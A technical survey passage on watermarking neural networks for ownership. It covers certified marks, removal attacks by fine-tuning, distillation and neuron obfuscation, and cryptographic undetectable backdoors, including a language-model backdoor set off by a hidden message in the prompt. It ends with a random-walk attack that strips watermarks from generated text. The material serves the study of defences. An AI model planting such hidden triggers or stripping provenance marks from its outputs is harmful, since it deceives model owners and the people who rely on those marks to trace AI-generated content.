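Bansal and colleagues trained on ordinary images and also used noisy copies of the network during training, so that the trigger labels would survive noise. Their three kinds of trigger were pictures with added text, pictures with added noise, and pictures from an unrelated collection. The table gives the trigger accuracy they could guarantee after any change to the weights shorter than the length at the top of each column.

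| Task and triggers | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, text | 95% | 47% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| MNIST, noise | 91% | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MNIST, unrelated | 94% | 45% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, text | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% | 5% |
| CIFAR-10, noise | 100% | 100% | 100% | 47% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, unrelated | 100% | 100% | 97% | 35% | 0% |

The certified radius is the largest length of weight change at which the guarantee still exceeds the detection threshold. In later tests, Bansal and colleagues set the threshold at 30%, which would give a radius of about 1 on CIFAR-10 and at most about 0.6 on MNIST. The guarantee covers only the survival of the labels. Bansal and colleagues assume without proof that a high trigger accuracy shows ownership.

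Marking doubled the training time and lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images from 89.3% to 86.0%. More noise gives a larger radius but lowers accuracy further. With $\sigma = 1.2$, the guarantee at length 1 rose from 51% to 98%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell to 84.2%.

*IPCert* (Jiang, Fang and Gong, 2023) enlarged the radius by taking a majority vote of the noisy copies on each trigger image. Suppose every noisy copy misses 30% of the triggers, but each misses different ones. The median accuracy is then 70%, but a majority vote recovers every label. If a trigger keeps its label in 90% of noisy copies, no change to the weights shorter than about $1.28\sigma$ can alter its majority label. On CIFAR-10, this method guaranteed all the trigger labels against changes up to a length of 1.25. The paper's own version of the older median test could lose a large fraction of the labels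 beyond a length of 0.75.

### How far fine-tuning moves the weights

Bansal and colleagues also measured how far ordinary attacks move the weights. One pass of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 at a low learning rate moved them by 2.85, and ten passes moved them by 8.45. With a learning rate ten times higher, the distances were 19.9 and 45.7. Distillation, which here meant training the network on its own outputs for unlabelled images, moved the weights almost as far in the first pass. They estimate that an attack moves the weights out of the certified region after 3% to 30% of one pass.

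In the experiments of Jiang, Fang and Gong, 50 passes of fine-tuning moved the weights of a CIFAR-10 network a distance of 15.8, more than 12 times their certified radius, and the network still classified 92% of ordinary test images correctly. A network retrained from new random weights would presumably end up even further from the original.

Bansal and colleagues argue that their radius is nevertheless substantial. They searched for the weight changes that most reduce ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 and found that a change of length 0.6 can lower it to 80.5%, and one of length 1.8 to 8.4%, which is no better than guessing. They conclude that certifying a radius above 1.8 would be meaningless because the region would include useless networks. This does not follow, because an owner loses nothing if the mark also survives in useless networks, and a larger radius would cover the many useful ones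 that fine-tuning produces.

The size of a change to the weights is also a poor predictor of whether it removes a watermark. Jiang, Fang and Gong marked a CIFAR-10 network with the trigger set of Adi and colleagues, without smoothing. After fine-tuning had moved the weights by 15.8, the network still gave 61% of the trigger labels. An attacker who knew the trigger set could reduce this to almost zero with a change of length 2, while keeping similar accuracy on ordinary images.

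### Removal attacks beyond the radius

Outside the certified radius, only experiments support Bansal and colleagues' mark. They gave the attacker as much data as the owner had used and 50 passes over it. The next table shows the trigger accuracy that remained on CIFAR-10. The first column of results is for a mark trained without noise, and the other two are for the new mark, tested with ordinary queries and with smoothing.

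| Attack | Older mark, queries | New mark, queries | New mark, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, higher rate | 14% | 11% | 100% |
| Distillation, top label only | 30% | 81% | 100% |
| Distillation, all probabilities | 81% | 100% | 100% |
| Distillation with a penalty on large weights | 8% | 27% | 0% |

The smoothed test often detected the watermark even after weight changes far larger than the certified radius, but fine-tuning erased the mark that an owner could detect with queries. An owner who suspects that a private service uses their model may therefore lack the evidence to demand its weights. The last attack, adapted from Shafieinejad and colleagues, brought the scores on both tests below the 30% threshold, so it removed the mark completely if the network stayed accurate. On CIFAR-100, fine-tuning at the higher learning rate reduced both scores to zero.

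Bansal and colleagues then tried 11 more attacks on CIFAR-10, limiting each to about an hour, roughly the time needed to train the network from scratch. None defeated both tests, but some defeated one of them quickly. Fine-tuning the whole network reduced trigger accuracy under ordinary queries to 15%, with accuracy falling below the threshold after 99 seconds. Resetting and retraining the last layer defeated the smoothed test in 32 seconds and made the network slightly more accurate on ordinary images. An owner who could run both tests would have caught each of these attackers, but an attacker could also combine the attacks.

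In the University of Maryland's article on the work, *UMD Researchers Create Unremovable Watermark to Secure Intellectual Property*, Nunez writes that nobody can remove the mark without major changes that compromise the model. The theorem does not show this, and the experiments contradict it for the smoothed test, which failed after half a minute of retraining with no loss of accuracy. Tom Goldstein, one of the researchers, makes a narrower claim in the same article that matches the theorem: small changes to the parameters cannot remove the mark. He adds that a successful change would have to be "very large", but the proof only covers changes up to a length of about 1, and a single pass of gentle fine-tuning exceeds that.

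Nunez also gives an unmarked model a one in 10 billion chance of matching ten triggers by accident. This figure assumes ten independent labels with ten possible values each. In the text-based scheme, all the triggers have the same label, so a model that happened to associate the added text with that label would match all ten.

### Changes that leave every output the same

A change to the weights can take a network outside the certified radius without affecting its outputs. Suppose two neurons in a hidden layer have incoming weight vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other. Swapping the neurons, together with their connections to the next layer, moves the incoming weights alone by a distance of 2. An attacker can also multiply a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number, which can move the weights any distance.

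Ordinary trigger queries give the same result after either change. The smoothed test also still works after reordering, even when the theorem does not apply, because every weight receives the same kind of noise. Rescaling is more dangerous because an attacker can make a neuron's incoming weights 1,000 times smaller and its outgoing weights 1,000 times larger. The same noise will then be much larger relative to the incoming weights, and the outgoing weights will amplify the error. The smoothed accuracy could then fall sharply even though the network's function is unchanged. An owner could prevent this by using a stored copy to restore the original scale before the test.

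Detectors that read the weights directly are more exposed. Yan, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation*, attacked them by adding dummy neurons, which change the size of a layer but not the network's output. The simplest kind has outgoing weights of zero, but an owner can easily spot and delete it. Two other kinds are harder to recognise:

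- The attacker adds several neurons with identical incoming weights and chooses outgoing weights that cancel, such as 5 and −5.
- The attacker replaces one neuron with several copies whose outgoing weights add up to the original. A neuron with an outgoing weight of 6 could become three neurons with weights 1, 2 and 3.

The attacker then shuffles and rescales the neurons to hide the additions. This requires no data, training or knowledge of the watermark. Yan and colleagues tested nine schemes that read marks from weights or internal activations, including that of Uchida and colleagues. Most of the detectors could no longer run because the layers were the wrong size. Yan and colleagues then added a step that deleted the neurons with the smallest weights until the sizes matched, but most of the messages were still unreadable. Adding fewer than 5% more neurons was enough in most cases. A network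 carrying the mark of Uchida and colleagues was 91.55% accurate before and after the attack.

The attack leaves a network's answers unchanged, so it does not affect detectors that rely only on those answers, such as trigger sets and tests on generated text. It works against detectors that depend on finding particular weights or activations in particular places. Some of the schemes that failed read activations rather than weights, so moving the mark from weights to activations does not protect it.

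An owner can sometimes reverse the damage. Yan and colleagues merged neurons whose incoming weights were proportional and deleted those that cancelled each other out, but they still could not read the messages because they did not know the original scale. They expected that an owner with the original marked network could recover the scale and the order.

In *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) confirmed this for all nine schemes on four types of network trained on MNIST. Their method runs the suspect network on test inputs, finds neurons whose activations are proportional, and merges or deletes them throughout, usually in less than a minute. They present it as working without the original network, but the perfect recovery scores depend on matching the result to a clean copy. Without that match, the scores for eight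 of the nine schemes stayed near chance. This matters little to an owner who has kept a copy, but an attacker might still make the duplicates less exact with some further training.

### Certificates that do not depend on Euclidean distance

*Dimension-independent Certified Neural Network Watermarks via Mollifier Smoothing* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) extended certification to other measures of distance, including the largest change to any single weight. Euclidean distance is a poor substitute for that measure in a large network, because changing each of 11 million weights by only 0.001 gives a Euclidean distance of 3.3. The new certificates still cover only changes within a fixed distance, so reordering and rescaling can take a network outside them.

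A more direct approach is to store the mark in a property of the weights that fine-tuning doesn't change. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Resistance of Neural Network Watermarking to Fine-tuning*, studied convolutional filters, small grids of weights that a network slides across an image. If each channel of a layer's input has the same value everywhere in the image, every weight in the corresponding grid receives the same update during training, so the differences between those weights never change. Tang and colleagues store the mark in frequency components of the filter that depend only on these differences. These components also change predictably when an attacker reorders or rescales the filter.

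Real inputs vary across an image, so the result holds only approximately, and only when they vary slowly. It also covers only changes made by ordinary training, not direct edits to the filters by an attacker who knows the scheme. Tang and colleagues rely on an extra training objective to make such edits damage the network.

*CREDIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) addresses model extraction and does not use weight distance. The owner adds Gaussian noise to the network's embeddings, the internal vectors that represent each input. To test a suspect network, the owner estimates the mutual information between the two networks' embeddings, which measures how much one set reveals about the other, and compares it with a threshold. Reordering the neurons does not change the mutual information.

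Shen and colleagues prove that the chance of a wrong verdict falls exponentially as the number of test inputs grows. But this guarantee covers only errors in estimating the mutual information, and it requires the true value to be above the threshold for a copied network and below it for an independent one. An attacker who trained a copy to give the same answers with very different embeddings might push the true value below the threshold. More test inputs would then make the detector more likely to miss the copy.

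## Undetectable backdoors as ownership marks

An owner can also try to hide a mark so that an attacker does not know what to change. This approach protects the watermarks for pseudorandom functions, and cryptographers have since used similar tools to hide backdoors in neural networks. These backdoors let the holder of a secret key turn almost any input into a special one, instead of relying on a fixed list of special inputs as a trigger set does.

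Most of this research concerns dishonest suppliers. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company plants a backdoor and then sells applicants small changes to their details that guarantee approval. An honest owner could use the same kind of backdoor to show that a model is theirs.

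A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can tell a backdoored model from an honestly trained one. Black-box undetectability covers algorithms that can only query the model, and white-box undetectability covers those that also see all the weights.

Neither definition covers an attacker who changes the model. Suppose the last binary digit of every trained weight is effectively random, and the owner replaces these digits with an encrypted message, which also looks random. An attacker without the key cannot detect the message but can still erase it by randomising the last digit of every weight, without noticeably reducing the model's accuracy.

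### A backdoor that checks a signature

The first construction by Goldwasser and colleagues uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret signing key can sign any message, and anyone can check the signature with a public key. Without the signing key, no efficient attacker can sign a new message, even after seeing many signed ones.

The backdoored classifier reads each input as three parts: a long part $w$, a single bit $y$, and a candidate signature $\sigma$ of $n$ bits. If $h$ is the original classifier, with outputs between −1 and 1, the new one computes

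$$\tilde{h}(w, y, \sigma) = \begin{cases} (-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature on } (w, y), \\ h(w, y, \sigma) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

To force an answer, the key holder keeps $w$ unchanged, sets $y$ to the desired answer and signs the pair. This changes at most $n + 1$ bits of the input.

The construction works for any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, exist. Even someone who has the code of $\tilde{h}$ cannot find an input on which it differs from $h$. Seeing some backdoored inputs also does not help anyone make new ones, a property that Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability.

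Non-replicability would be useful in an ownership dispute, because the owner could demonstrate the backdoor repeatedly without revealing the key. A judge could choose $w$ and $y$ and ask the owner for a signature. An unmarked classifier with two possible answers would give the requested one about half the time, so its chance of passing 20 such tests would be about one in a million. The judge should also check the signatures against a public key that the owner published earlier, because small changes to an input can flip the answers of many ordinary classifiers.

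An attacker who has the weights and recognises the signature check can remove the mark by disconnecting the check, which runs beside the original network and feeds a switch that selects the final output. Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the check. They show that a four-layer network can perform it for some signature schemes, which would make it look more natural, but they do not prove that this version is white-box undetectable.

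An attacker who can only query the marked classifier $\tilde{h}$ can extract it by training a copy on its answers. Except with negligible probability, the attacker never finds an input on which $\tilde{h}$ and the unmarked classifier $h$ differ, so every answer they collect is one that $h$ would have given. The copy therefore contains no information about the signing key, and the proof that queries cannot detect this mark is also a proof that extraction removes it.

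### What persistence to gradient descent guarantees

The signature check is better protected against fine-tuning. Ordinary training data contains no valid signatures, so the check outputs "no" on every training example. If its last unit is a ReLU or a threshold, the gradient for every weight inside the check is zero, and gradient descent does not change those weights.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove more generally that a network with yes-or-no outputs can be converted into one that computes the same function and stays the same through any number of gradient steps. They take three copies of the network and add an output unit that takes a majority vote, which makes the new network about three times as large. A small change to one weight in a copy can affect only that copy, and the other two outvote it. A small change to the voting unit does not alter the result either. The gradient is therefore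 zero for every weight on every input.

They call such a network persistent, but this is much weaker than the persistency that Adi and colleagues require, which covers every way of obtaining an unmarked model quickly. An attacker can avoid gradient descent by keeping one of the three copies and deleting the other two, or by adding noise to all the weights at once. The proof also covers only training objectives that depend on the network's outputs. A penalty on large weights, which Shafieinejad and colleagues used in their faster removal attack, acts on the weights directly and can still change them.

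Freezing the whole network has a drawback for the owner too, because a customer who tried to fine-tune it would immediately notice that nothing changed. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor can be both white-box undetectable and persistent.

### Backdoors in random features

Their white-box construction applies to random Fourier features, a method for training a classifier with one hidden layer. The hidden layer uses random Gaussian vectors $g_1, \dots, g_m$ and random offsets $b_1, \dots, b_m$, which never change. Training sets only the output weights $w_i$, and the classifier returns the sign of

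$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big).$$

The supplier plants a backdoor by picking a secret vector $s$ and drawing each $g_i$ so that $\langle g_i, s\rangle$ is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $s$ to an input then shifts the angle inside every cosine by almost exactly an odd multiple of $\pi$, which reverses the cosine's sign. The sum therefore changes sign, and so does the answer, unless the sum was too close to zero.

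The supplier runs the honest training algorithm on the honest data and tampers only with the random numbers. The vectors $g_i$ lie in thin parallel layers perpendicular to $s$, but to someone who does not know $s$ they look like ordinary Gaussian noise. Finding the layers would require solving a continuous version of learning with errors, which is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). A second construction, for networks with one layer of ReLU units, relies on the difficulty of detecting a sparse direction planted in random data.

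This backdoor would make a poor ownership mark. The owner always adds the same vector, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can recover the key by subtracting one from the other. Flipping the model's answer is also weak evidence of ownership. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. They credit this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

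A thief who runs the model as a private service could also disable the backdoor without looking for it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a defence that averages the model's answers over several copies of each input, each with random noise added. If the true labels vary smoothly, this reduces accuracy only slightly and cancels any backdoor that relies on input changes much smaller than the noise. The defence can fail if the key holder expects the noise and prepares larger changes.

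### Backdoors in obfuscated networks

In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues extended white-box undetectability to networks trained by any method. They assume that honest developers also obfuscate their networks before release, for example to protect trade secrets. The supplier converts the trained network into a circuit of logic gates, adds the backdoor, applies indistinguishability obfuscation, and converts the result back into a network.

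The trigger is in the least significant bits of the input and has two parts. One is a valid signature on the remaining bits, which makes the backdoor non-replicable. The other is a secret seed $s^*$. The circuit stores the output of a pseudorandom generator on $s^*$, and the backdoor activates only for a seed that produces this output.

The seed makes the backdoor undetectable. The generator stretches $\lambda$ bits into $2\lambda$ bits, so its outputs make up at most a fraction $2^{-\lambda}$ of all strings of that length. If the supplier had stored a truly random string instead, almost certainly no seed would open the backdoor, and the circuit would compute the same function as the honest one. Obfuscation would then hide the difference between the two circuits. Since nobody can efficiently tell the stored output from a random string, nobody can efficiently tell the backdoored network from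 the honest one.

This seems to fix the weakness of attaching a marked pseudorandom function to a network, because obfuscating the two together prevents an attacker from cutting out the mark. But the attacker can still set the least significant bits of every input to zero before it reaches the obfuscated network. This keeps the seed and the signature from reaching the backdoor, and it hardly changes the ordinary answers because the construction assumes that the network responds only slightly to small changes. Kalavasis and colleagues acknowledge that adding noise to the input would defeat their backdoor, but expect that modified versions could survive such defences.

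The same trick fails against a pseudorandom function because its outputs on neighbouring inputs are unrelated. A pirate who changed the last bits of every input would get the wrong output almost every time.

Kalavasis and colleagues also describe a backdoor for language models that activates when the prompt contains a hidden message. The message could be, for example, a pattern of deliberate spelling mistakes, which a second language model would remove by correcting the spelling. This version does not use signatures, so anyone who learns the seed can reuse it.

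The amount of computation required is a further obstacle. The procedure runs in polynomial time, but Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions "purely theoretical" and give no measured running times. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers already takes thousands of logic gates, and the developer would have to obfuscate a circuit that contains every multiplication in the network. Bogdanov and colleagues describe such constructions as far from practical. Obfuscation also disguises the backdoor only if honest developers release obfuscated networks too, since any obfuscated network would otherwise stand out.

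### A planted vector in the first layer

Bogdanov and colleagues avoid obfuscation, and they explicitly propose their backdoor as a proof of ownership. It lets the owner find two different inputs with almost the same output, which they call a collision. Their networks have the form $M(x) = g(Ax)$ and meet three conditions:

- The first layer is an $m \times n$ matrix $A$ of random Gaussian numbers with $m$ smaller than $n$, and training never changes it. Such a matrix compresses the input while roughly preserving distances.
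- The remaining layers, $g$, neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. Their distortion $\beta$ is the largest factor by which they can stretch a distance divided by the smallest.
- The inputs are lists of whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values.

To plant the backdoor, the owner picks a random vector $z$ whose $n$ entries are all $+1$ or $-1$. For an ordinary Gaussian row $a_i$, the product $\langle a_i, z\rangle$ would typically be about $\sqrt{n}$ in size. The owner instead draws a number $b_i$ between $-\kappa\sqrt{n}$ and $\kappa\sqrt{n}$, where $\kappa$ is about $2^{-n/m}$, and then draws the row from the Gaussian vectors that satisfy $\langle a_i, z\rangle = b_i$. In practice, this means drawing an ordinary row $r_i$ and correcting it along $z$:

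$$a_i = r_i + \frac{b_i - \langle r_i, z\rangle}{n}\, z.$$

All the entries of $Az$ are now small. For any input $x$, the first layer gives nearly the same result on $x$ and $x + z$, and the later layers cannot increase the difference by much. To find such a pair without knowing $z$, an attacker would have to find a vector of small integers that $A$ maps almost to zero, which is hard if standard lattice problems are hard.

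The planted matrix is not exactly Gaussian. A matrix that sends many $\pm 1$ vectors close to zero is more likely to come up, since the owner could have started from any of them. Bogdanov and colleagues show that the number of such vectors varies little between matrices when $m$ is much smaller than $n$, so the bias is slight. They measure it by total variation distance, the largest difference between the rates at which any test, even with unlimited computing power, flags planted and honest models. Up to logarithmic factors, this distance is at most on the order of $\sqrt{m/n}$.

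The bound cannot be improved, apart from those factors, because a simple test that sums the squares of the entries of $A$ comes close to it. The sum is slightly smaller than it should be because the correction removes almost all of each row's component along $z$. An advantage of $\sqrt{m/n}$ is not negligible in the cryptographic sense. Reducing it to 1% would require the first layer to compress its input by a factor of 10,000.

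Backdoor strength measures what the key is worth. It is the smallest gap between two outputs that an efficient attacker can find, divided by the largest gap for the owner's pairs. The key gives an advantage only if the strength exceeds 1. The theorem guarantees a strength of at least about

$$\frac{2^{n/m}}{\sqrt{nm}\;\beta}.$$

In the ownership proof, the owner shows $z$ to a verifier, who queries the model twice, on the all-zero input and on $z$, and accepts if the outputs are close enough. The owner always succeeds, and an efficient forger who has all the weights succeeds only with negligible probability. Showing $z$ lets others reuse it, but the owner could instead use a zero-knowledge proof to show that they know a suitable $z$ without revealing it.

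The verifier needs the model's detailed numerical output. An ordinary classifier gives many pairs of different pictures the same label, so matching labels would prove nothing.

### What the guarantee is worth at realistic sizes

Bogdanov and colleagues tested the idea on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing. Their first layer maps $n = 784$ pixels to $m = 256$ numbers. The network outputs an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the picture, instead of ten class scores, which would compress too much to satisfy the second condition. A simple classifier trained on the embeddings labels about 89% of test pictures correctly, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. Accuracy fell to 86.5% when the researchers reduced the contrast of the pictures to make room for an enlarged copy of $z$. In their example, the embedding of an ankle boot is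 much closer to the embedding of the same boot with the pattern added than to that of another boot.

At these sizes the theorem guarantees almost nothing. The bound on detection, ignoring hidden factors, is $\sqrt{256/784} \approx 0.57$, which would allow a test that flags 57% of planted models and no honest ones. The simple sum-of-squares test is weaker. The sum averages 200,704 for an honest matrix and about 255 less for a planted one, with a standard deviation of about 634, so the test would classify a model correctly about 58% of the time.

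The guaranteed strength is $2^{784/256}/\sqrt{784 \times 256} \approx 8.4/448 \approx 0.019$ before dividing by the distortion. Each leaky ReLU layer in this network can reduce it by another factor of 100.

The low figure reflects more than a weakness of the proof. With $\kappa = 2^{-n/m} \approx 0.12$, adding $z$ typically moves the first layer's output by about 31. Changing one pixel by a single grey level moves it by only about 16, so someone without the key can find a closer pair than the owner. With 784 pixels, the formula exceeds 1 only if the first layer has at most about 96 outputs, again before counting distortion.

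In practice, the owner can choose a much smaller $\kappa$ and give up the statistical guarantee. Bogdanov and colleagues did this with single-layer matrices that had 100 inputs and 10, 20 or 30 outputs. The best of three methods for finding collisions left a gap 200 to 400 million times as large as the owner's. A fourth method, the LLL algorithm for finding short lattice vectors, can recover $z$ if $\kappa$ is too small. In tests with up to 50 inputs, it failed once $\kappa$ was at least $10^{-m/3}$.

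An honestly generated matrix almost never maps any $\pm 1$ vector so close to zero, so an unlimited search would expose the planted matrices. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that no efficient test can detect them, but they do not prove this. A standard statistical test found nothing unusual in the rows of one planted matrix. This is weak evidence, because the test only checks whether the numbers in each row follow a bell curve.

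Two other constructions from 2026 target more realistic image classifiers but rely on computational or experimental evidence of undetectability. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, hide a sparse secret in already trained classifiers. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, place the backdoor in a network's internal representations and report that it survived several defences applied after training.

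### Noise removes the planted vector

The ownership theorem states that the mark is hard to detect and hard to forge. Bogdanov and colleagues do not discuss whether an attacker can remove it, but a simple attack suggests that removal is easy.

Suppose an attacker adds independent Gaussian noise to every weight in the first layer, with a standard deviation of $\tau$ compared with 1 for the weights themselves. If $E$ is a matrix of standard Gaussian noise, the new layer maps the planted vector to

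$$(A + \tau E)z = Az + \tau Ez.$$

The entries of $Az$ are tiny, but those of $\tau Ez$ are about $\tau\sqrt{n}$ in size. The planted vector now produces a gap about $\tau$ times as large as a random $\pm 1$ vector would. The layer's output on an ordinary input changes by only a fraction of about $\tau$.

The verifier cannot accept larger gaps, because forgers can produce them too. In the experiments with 100 inputs, the best forgeries had gaps between 1% and 2.4% of the gap for a random vector. Noise with $\tau$ between 0.01 and 0.024 would therefore make the owner's proof no better than a forgery. The attacker needs no data, training or knowledge of $z$ to add this noise, which would probably reduce accuracy only slightly. The owner might recover the original weights by comparing the stolen model with a stored copy, but then the copy would be the evidence of ownership.

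### Removal without detection

Undetectability restricts the attacker because any efficient procedure must behave nearly the same on marked and unmarked models. The attacker therefore cannot target the mark or check whether it has been removed. This is enough to protect the mark in a pseudorandom function, whose special input looks like any other.

The network backdoors lack this protection because their special behaviour depends on details that the ordinary task does not need, such as the last bits of an input or an almost exact cancellation in the first layer. An attacker can disturb those details everywhere while barely changing the ordinary answers. An owner might use triggers that look exactly like ordinary inputs, but for some tasks even that would not help.

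Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, remove backdoors without looking for them. Their method uses random self-reducibility, which means that one can work out the answer to any question from the answers to random questions. A linear function $f$ on whole numbers modulo a prime is the simplest example. For any input $x$ and a random input $u$,

$$f(x) = f(x + u) - f(u).$$

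Suppose a model of $f$ is wrong on 5% of inputs, including $x$, where the owner has planted a false answer. To correct it, the attacker picks a random $u$, queries the model at $x + u$ and $u$, and subtracts the second answer from the first. Each query is uniformly random on its own, so the chance that either answer is wrong is at most 10%. If the attacker repeats this with 25 random values of $u$ and takes the majority result, the chance of error is less than one in six million, and the attacker never learns whether the original answer at $x$ was false.

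Averaging over noise near $x$ fails if the owner has planted false answers throughout that neighbourhood. Self-reduction avoids this problem because it uses answers from the whole range of inputs, and the owner cannot falsify many of those without ruining the model.

Functions of real numbers need more care, because $x + u$ may fall outside the region where the model works. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues instead choose two points on a line through $x$, in such a way that each point on its own is uniformly random over the region. If the points are at distances $r$ and $r'$ from $x$ and the model answers $y$ and $y'$, a linear function must have the value

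$$\frac{r'y - ry'}{r' - r}$$

at $x$. They repeat this and take the median. In $n$ dimensions, most of the region's volume lies far from $x$, so the two points tend to be close together compared with their distance from $x$. Extending the line back to $x$ therefore magnifies small errors by a factor of about $n$.

The theorems apply when the true labels are close to one of the functions in the table. For linear functions and polynomials, the loss is the share of answers that are off by more than a cutoff. The table shows how much this cutoff has to grow.

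| True labels | Loss | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier-heavy function | Squared error | about $\tau^2$ | about $\tau^2$ |
| Linear function | Share beyond a cutoff | $\delta/20n$ | $\delta$ |
| Linear function with harmless noise | Share beyond a cutoff | $\delta/n$ | $\delta/n^{1/10}$ |
| Polynomial of degree $d$ | Share beyond a cutoff | $\delta/O(nd^2)^d$ | $\delta$ |

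A Fourier-heavy function on bit strings is a weighted sum of parities in which every weight has magnitude at least $\tau$. Examples include shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few bits. The theorem also has a version for yes-or-no labels that counts wrong answers. The attacker queries the suspect model to find which parities matter, then estimates their weights afresh from labelled examples. The new model's distribution is almost the same whatever the owner planted, so no mark in the old model's behaviour can survive. The other methods correct one answer at a time and, for plain linear functions and polynomials, need no labelled examples.

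Removing a backdoor can take much less computation than retraining. For yes-or-no functions on $n$ bits that combine at most about $\log n$ bits at a time, the attacker can remove any backdoor in polynomial time if the suspect model's error is at most on the order of $1/n^2$. Researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn all such functions from random examples. Adi and colleagues' persistency condition is meant to rule out this advantage of starting with the marked model. The comparison is inexact because their definition also lets the attacker ask for the true label of any chosen input, which would make these functions easy to learn from scratch.

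These results do not extend directly to image classifiers or language models. They require inputs spread uniformly over a known region and a simple rule behind the true labels. They can also lose a lot of precision. For a linear function of 784 pixels, the suspect model would have to be about 16,000 times as precise as the corrected answers. Nobody knows a rule for computing a photograph's correct label from the labels of random other photographs, so a trigger set of ordinary-looking photographs might resist this attack, but an attacker could still override its false labels with a second classifier.

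## The random-walk attack on watermarked outputs

Self-reduction removes a watermark without locating it, but it works only where a simple rule connects the right answers to different questions. Zhang and colleagues' attack on generated text and images needs no such rule. The attacker makes a long series of small random changes to a marked answer and keeps only those that leave it as good as before. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under two assumptions, this removes any output watermark that has a low false positive rate, even if the attacker knows neither the key nor the scheme.

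The proof depends on the attacker being able to change the answer's meaning as long as they preserve its quality. If a prompt asks for a story, for example, a model could hide its watermark in the characters' names, and an attacker who had to keep the names could not remove it.

### The two oracles and the graph of acceptable answers

A quality function $Q(x, y)$ gives the answer $y$ to the prompt $x$ a score between 0 and 1. The first assumption is that the attacker has a quality oracle, a procedure that computes this score for any answer. The second is that the attacker has a perturbation oracle $P$, which makes a small random change to an answer. For every answer $y$, the change must preserve quality with at least some fixed probability:

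$$\Pr[Q(x, P(x, y)) \ge Q(x, y)] \ge \varepsilon_{\text{pert}}.$$

In practice, $P$ can delete a few words and use a small unwatermarked language model to fill the gap. The attack can work even if $P$ fails most of the time, because the attacker can discard the failures.

The acceptable answers form a graph. Each answer that scores at least $q$ is a point, and an arrow leads from one point to another if $P$ can turn the first answer into the second. The attack is a random walk on this graph:

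1. Score the marked answer and set the minimum $q$ to that score.
2. Use $P$ to produce a variant of the current answer.
3. If the variant scores at least $q$, make it the current answer. Otherwise, keep the old one.
4. Repeat this $t$ times and output the current answer.

### Why a long enough walk removes the mark

The proof is simplest if $P$ always preserves quality and the attacker fixes $q$ before the owner picks the key. The graph has to meet two conditions. It must be connected, so that a path of arrows leads from every acceptable answer to every other. It must also be aperiodic, which rules out walks that can return to an answer only after, say, an even number of steps. The argument then runs as follows:

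1. By a standard theorem, the walk converges to a single stationary distribution $\pi$, wherever it starts. The mixing time is the number of steps it needs to come within a small distance $\varepsilon_{\text{dist}}$ of $\pi$.
2. The distribution $\pi$ depends on the prompt, the minimum score and $P$, but not on the key.
3. If the false positive rate is $\varepsilon_{\text{pos}}$, the detector flags any fixed answer with probability at most $\varepsilon_{\text{pos}}$ over the random choice of key. The same limit therefore applies to an answer drawn from $\pi$.
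4. After the mixing time, the attacker's answer escapes detection with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon_{\text{pos}} - \varepsilon_{\text{dist}}$.

No attacker without the key can be sure of succeeding with probability above $1 - \varepsilon_{\text{pos}}$, since the detector may flag even an unrelated answer with probability $\varepsilon_{\text{pos}}$. If $P$ sometimes fails, the attacker needs about $1/\varepsilon_{\text{pert}}$ times as many attempts.

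The published theorem guarantees a success probability of about $(1 - \varepsilon_{\text{pos}})/2$, because it assumes the graph is connected only for minimum scores at or above the median quality of watermarked answers. If the graph is also connected for lower minimum scores, the guarantee approaches $1 - \varepsilon_{\text{pos}}$.

The published proof has a gap, however. It sets $q$ to the marked answer's score, which can depend on the key, but then treats $\pi$ as independent of the key. Suppose that answers fall into 100 grades, each with ten times as many answers as the next better grade. The key determines a grade, with each grade equally likely. The model answers only at that grade, and the detector flags every answer of that grade. Any fixed answer then has a 1% chance of being a false positive. If the walk is equally likely to end at any acceptable answer, it ends at the original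 grade at least 90% of the time, and the detector still flags the result. An attacker who also accepts answers one grade worse would escape about 91% of the time. This watermark is impractical, but it shows that the theorem must either use a minimum score chosen independently of the key or allow a small loss of quality.

### A toy graph

Suppose an essay has 100 places where either of two synonyms fits equally well, and everything else is fixed. There are $2^{100}$ acceptable essays, each linked to the 100 others that differ from it in one word. At each step, the attacker picks a place at random and tosses a coin to choose between its two synonyms.

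Half of the synonyms are green, and the watermarked essay uses 80 green ones, so its score is $z = (80 - 50)/5 = 6$. After $t$ steps, the probability that no coin has been tossed for a given place is $0.99^t$, so the average score is $6 \times 0.99^t$.

| Steps | Places not yet changed or re-chosen | Average $z$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 6.0 |
| 40 | 67 | 4.0 |
| 130 | 27 | 1.6 |
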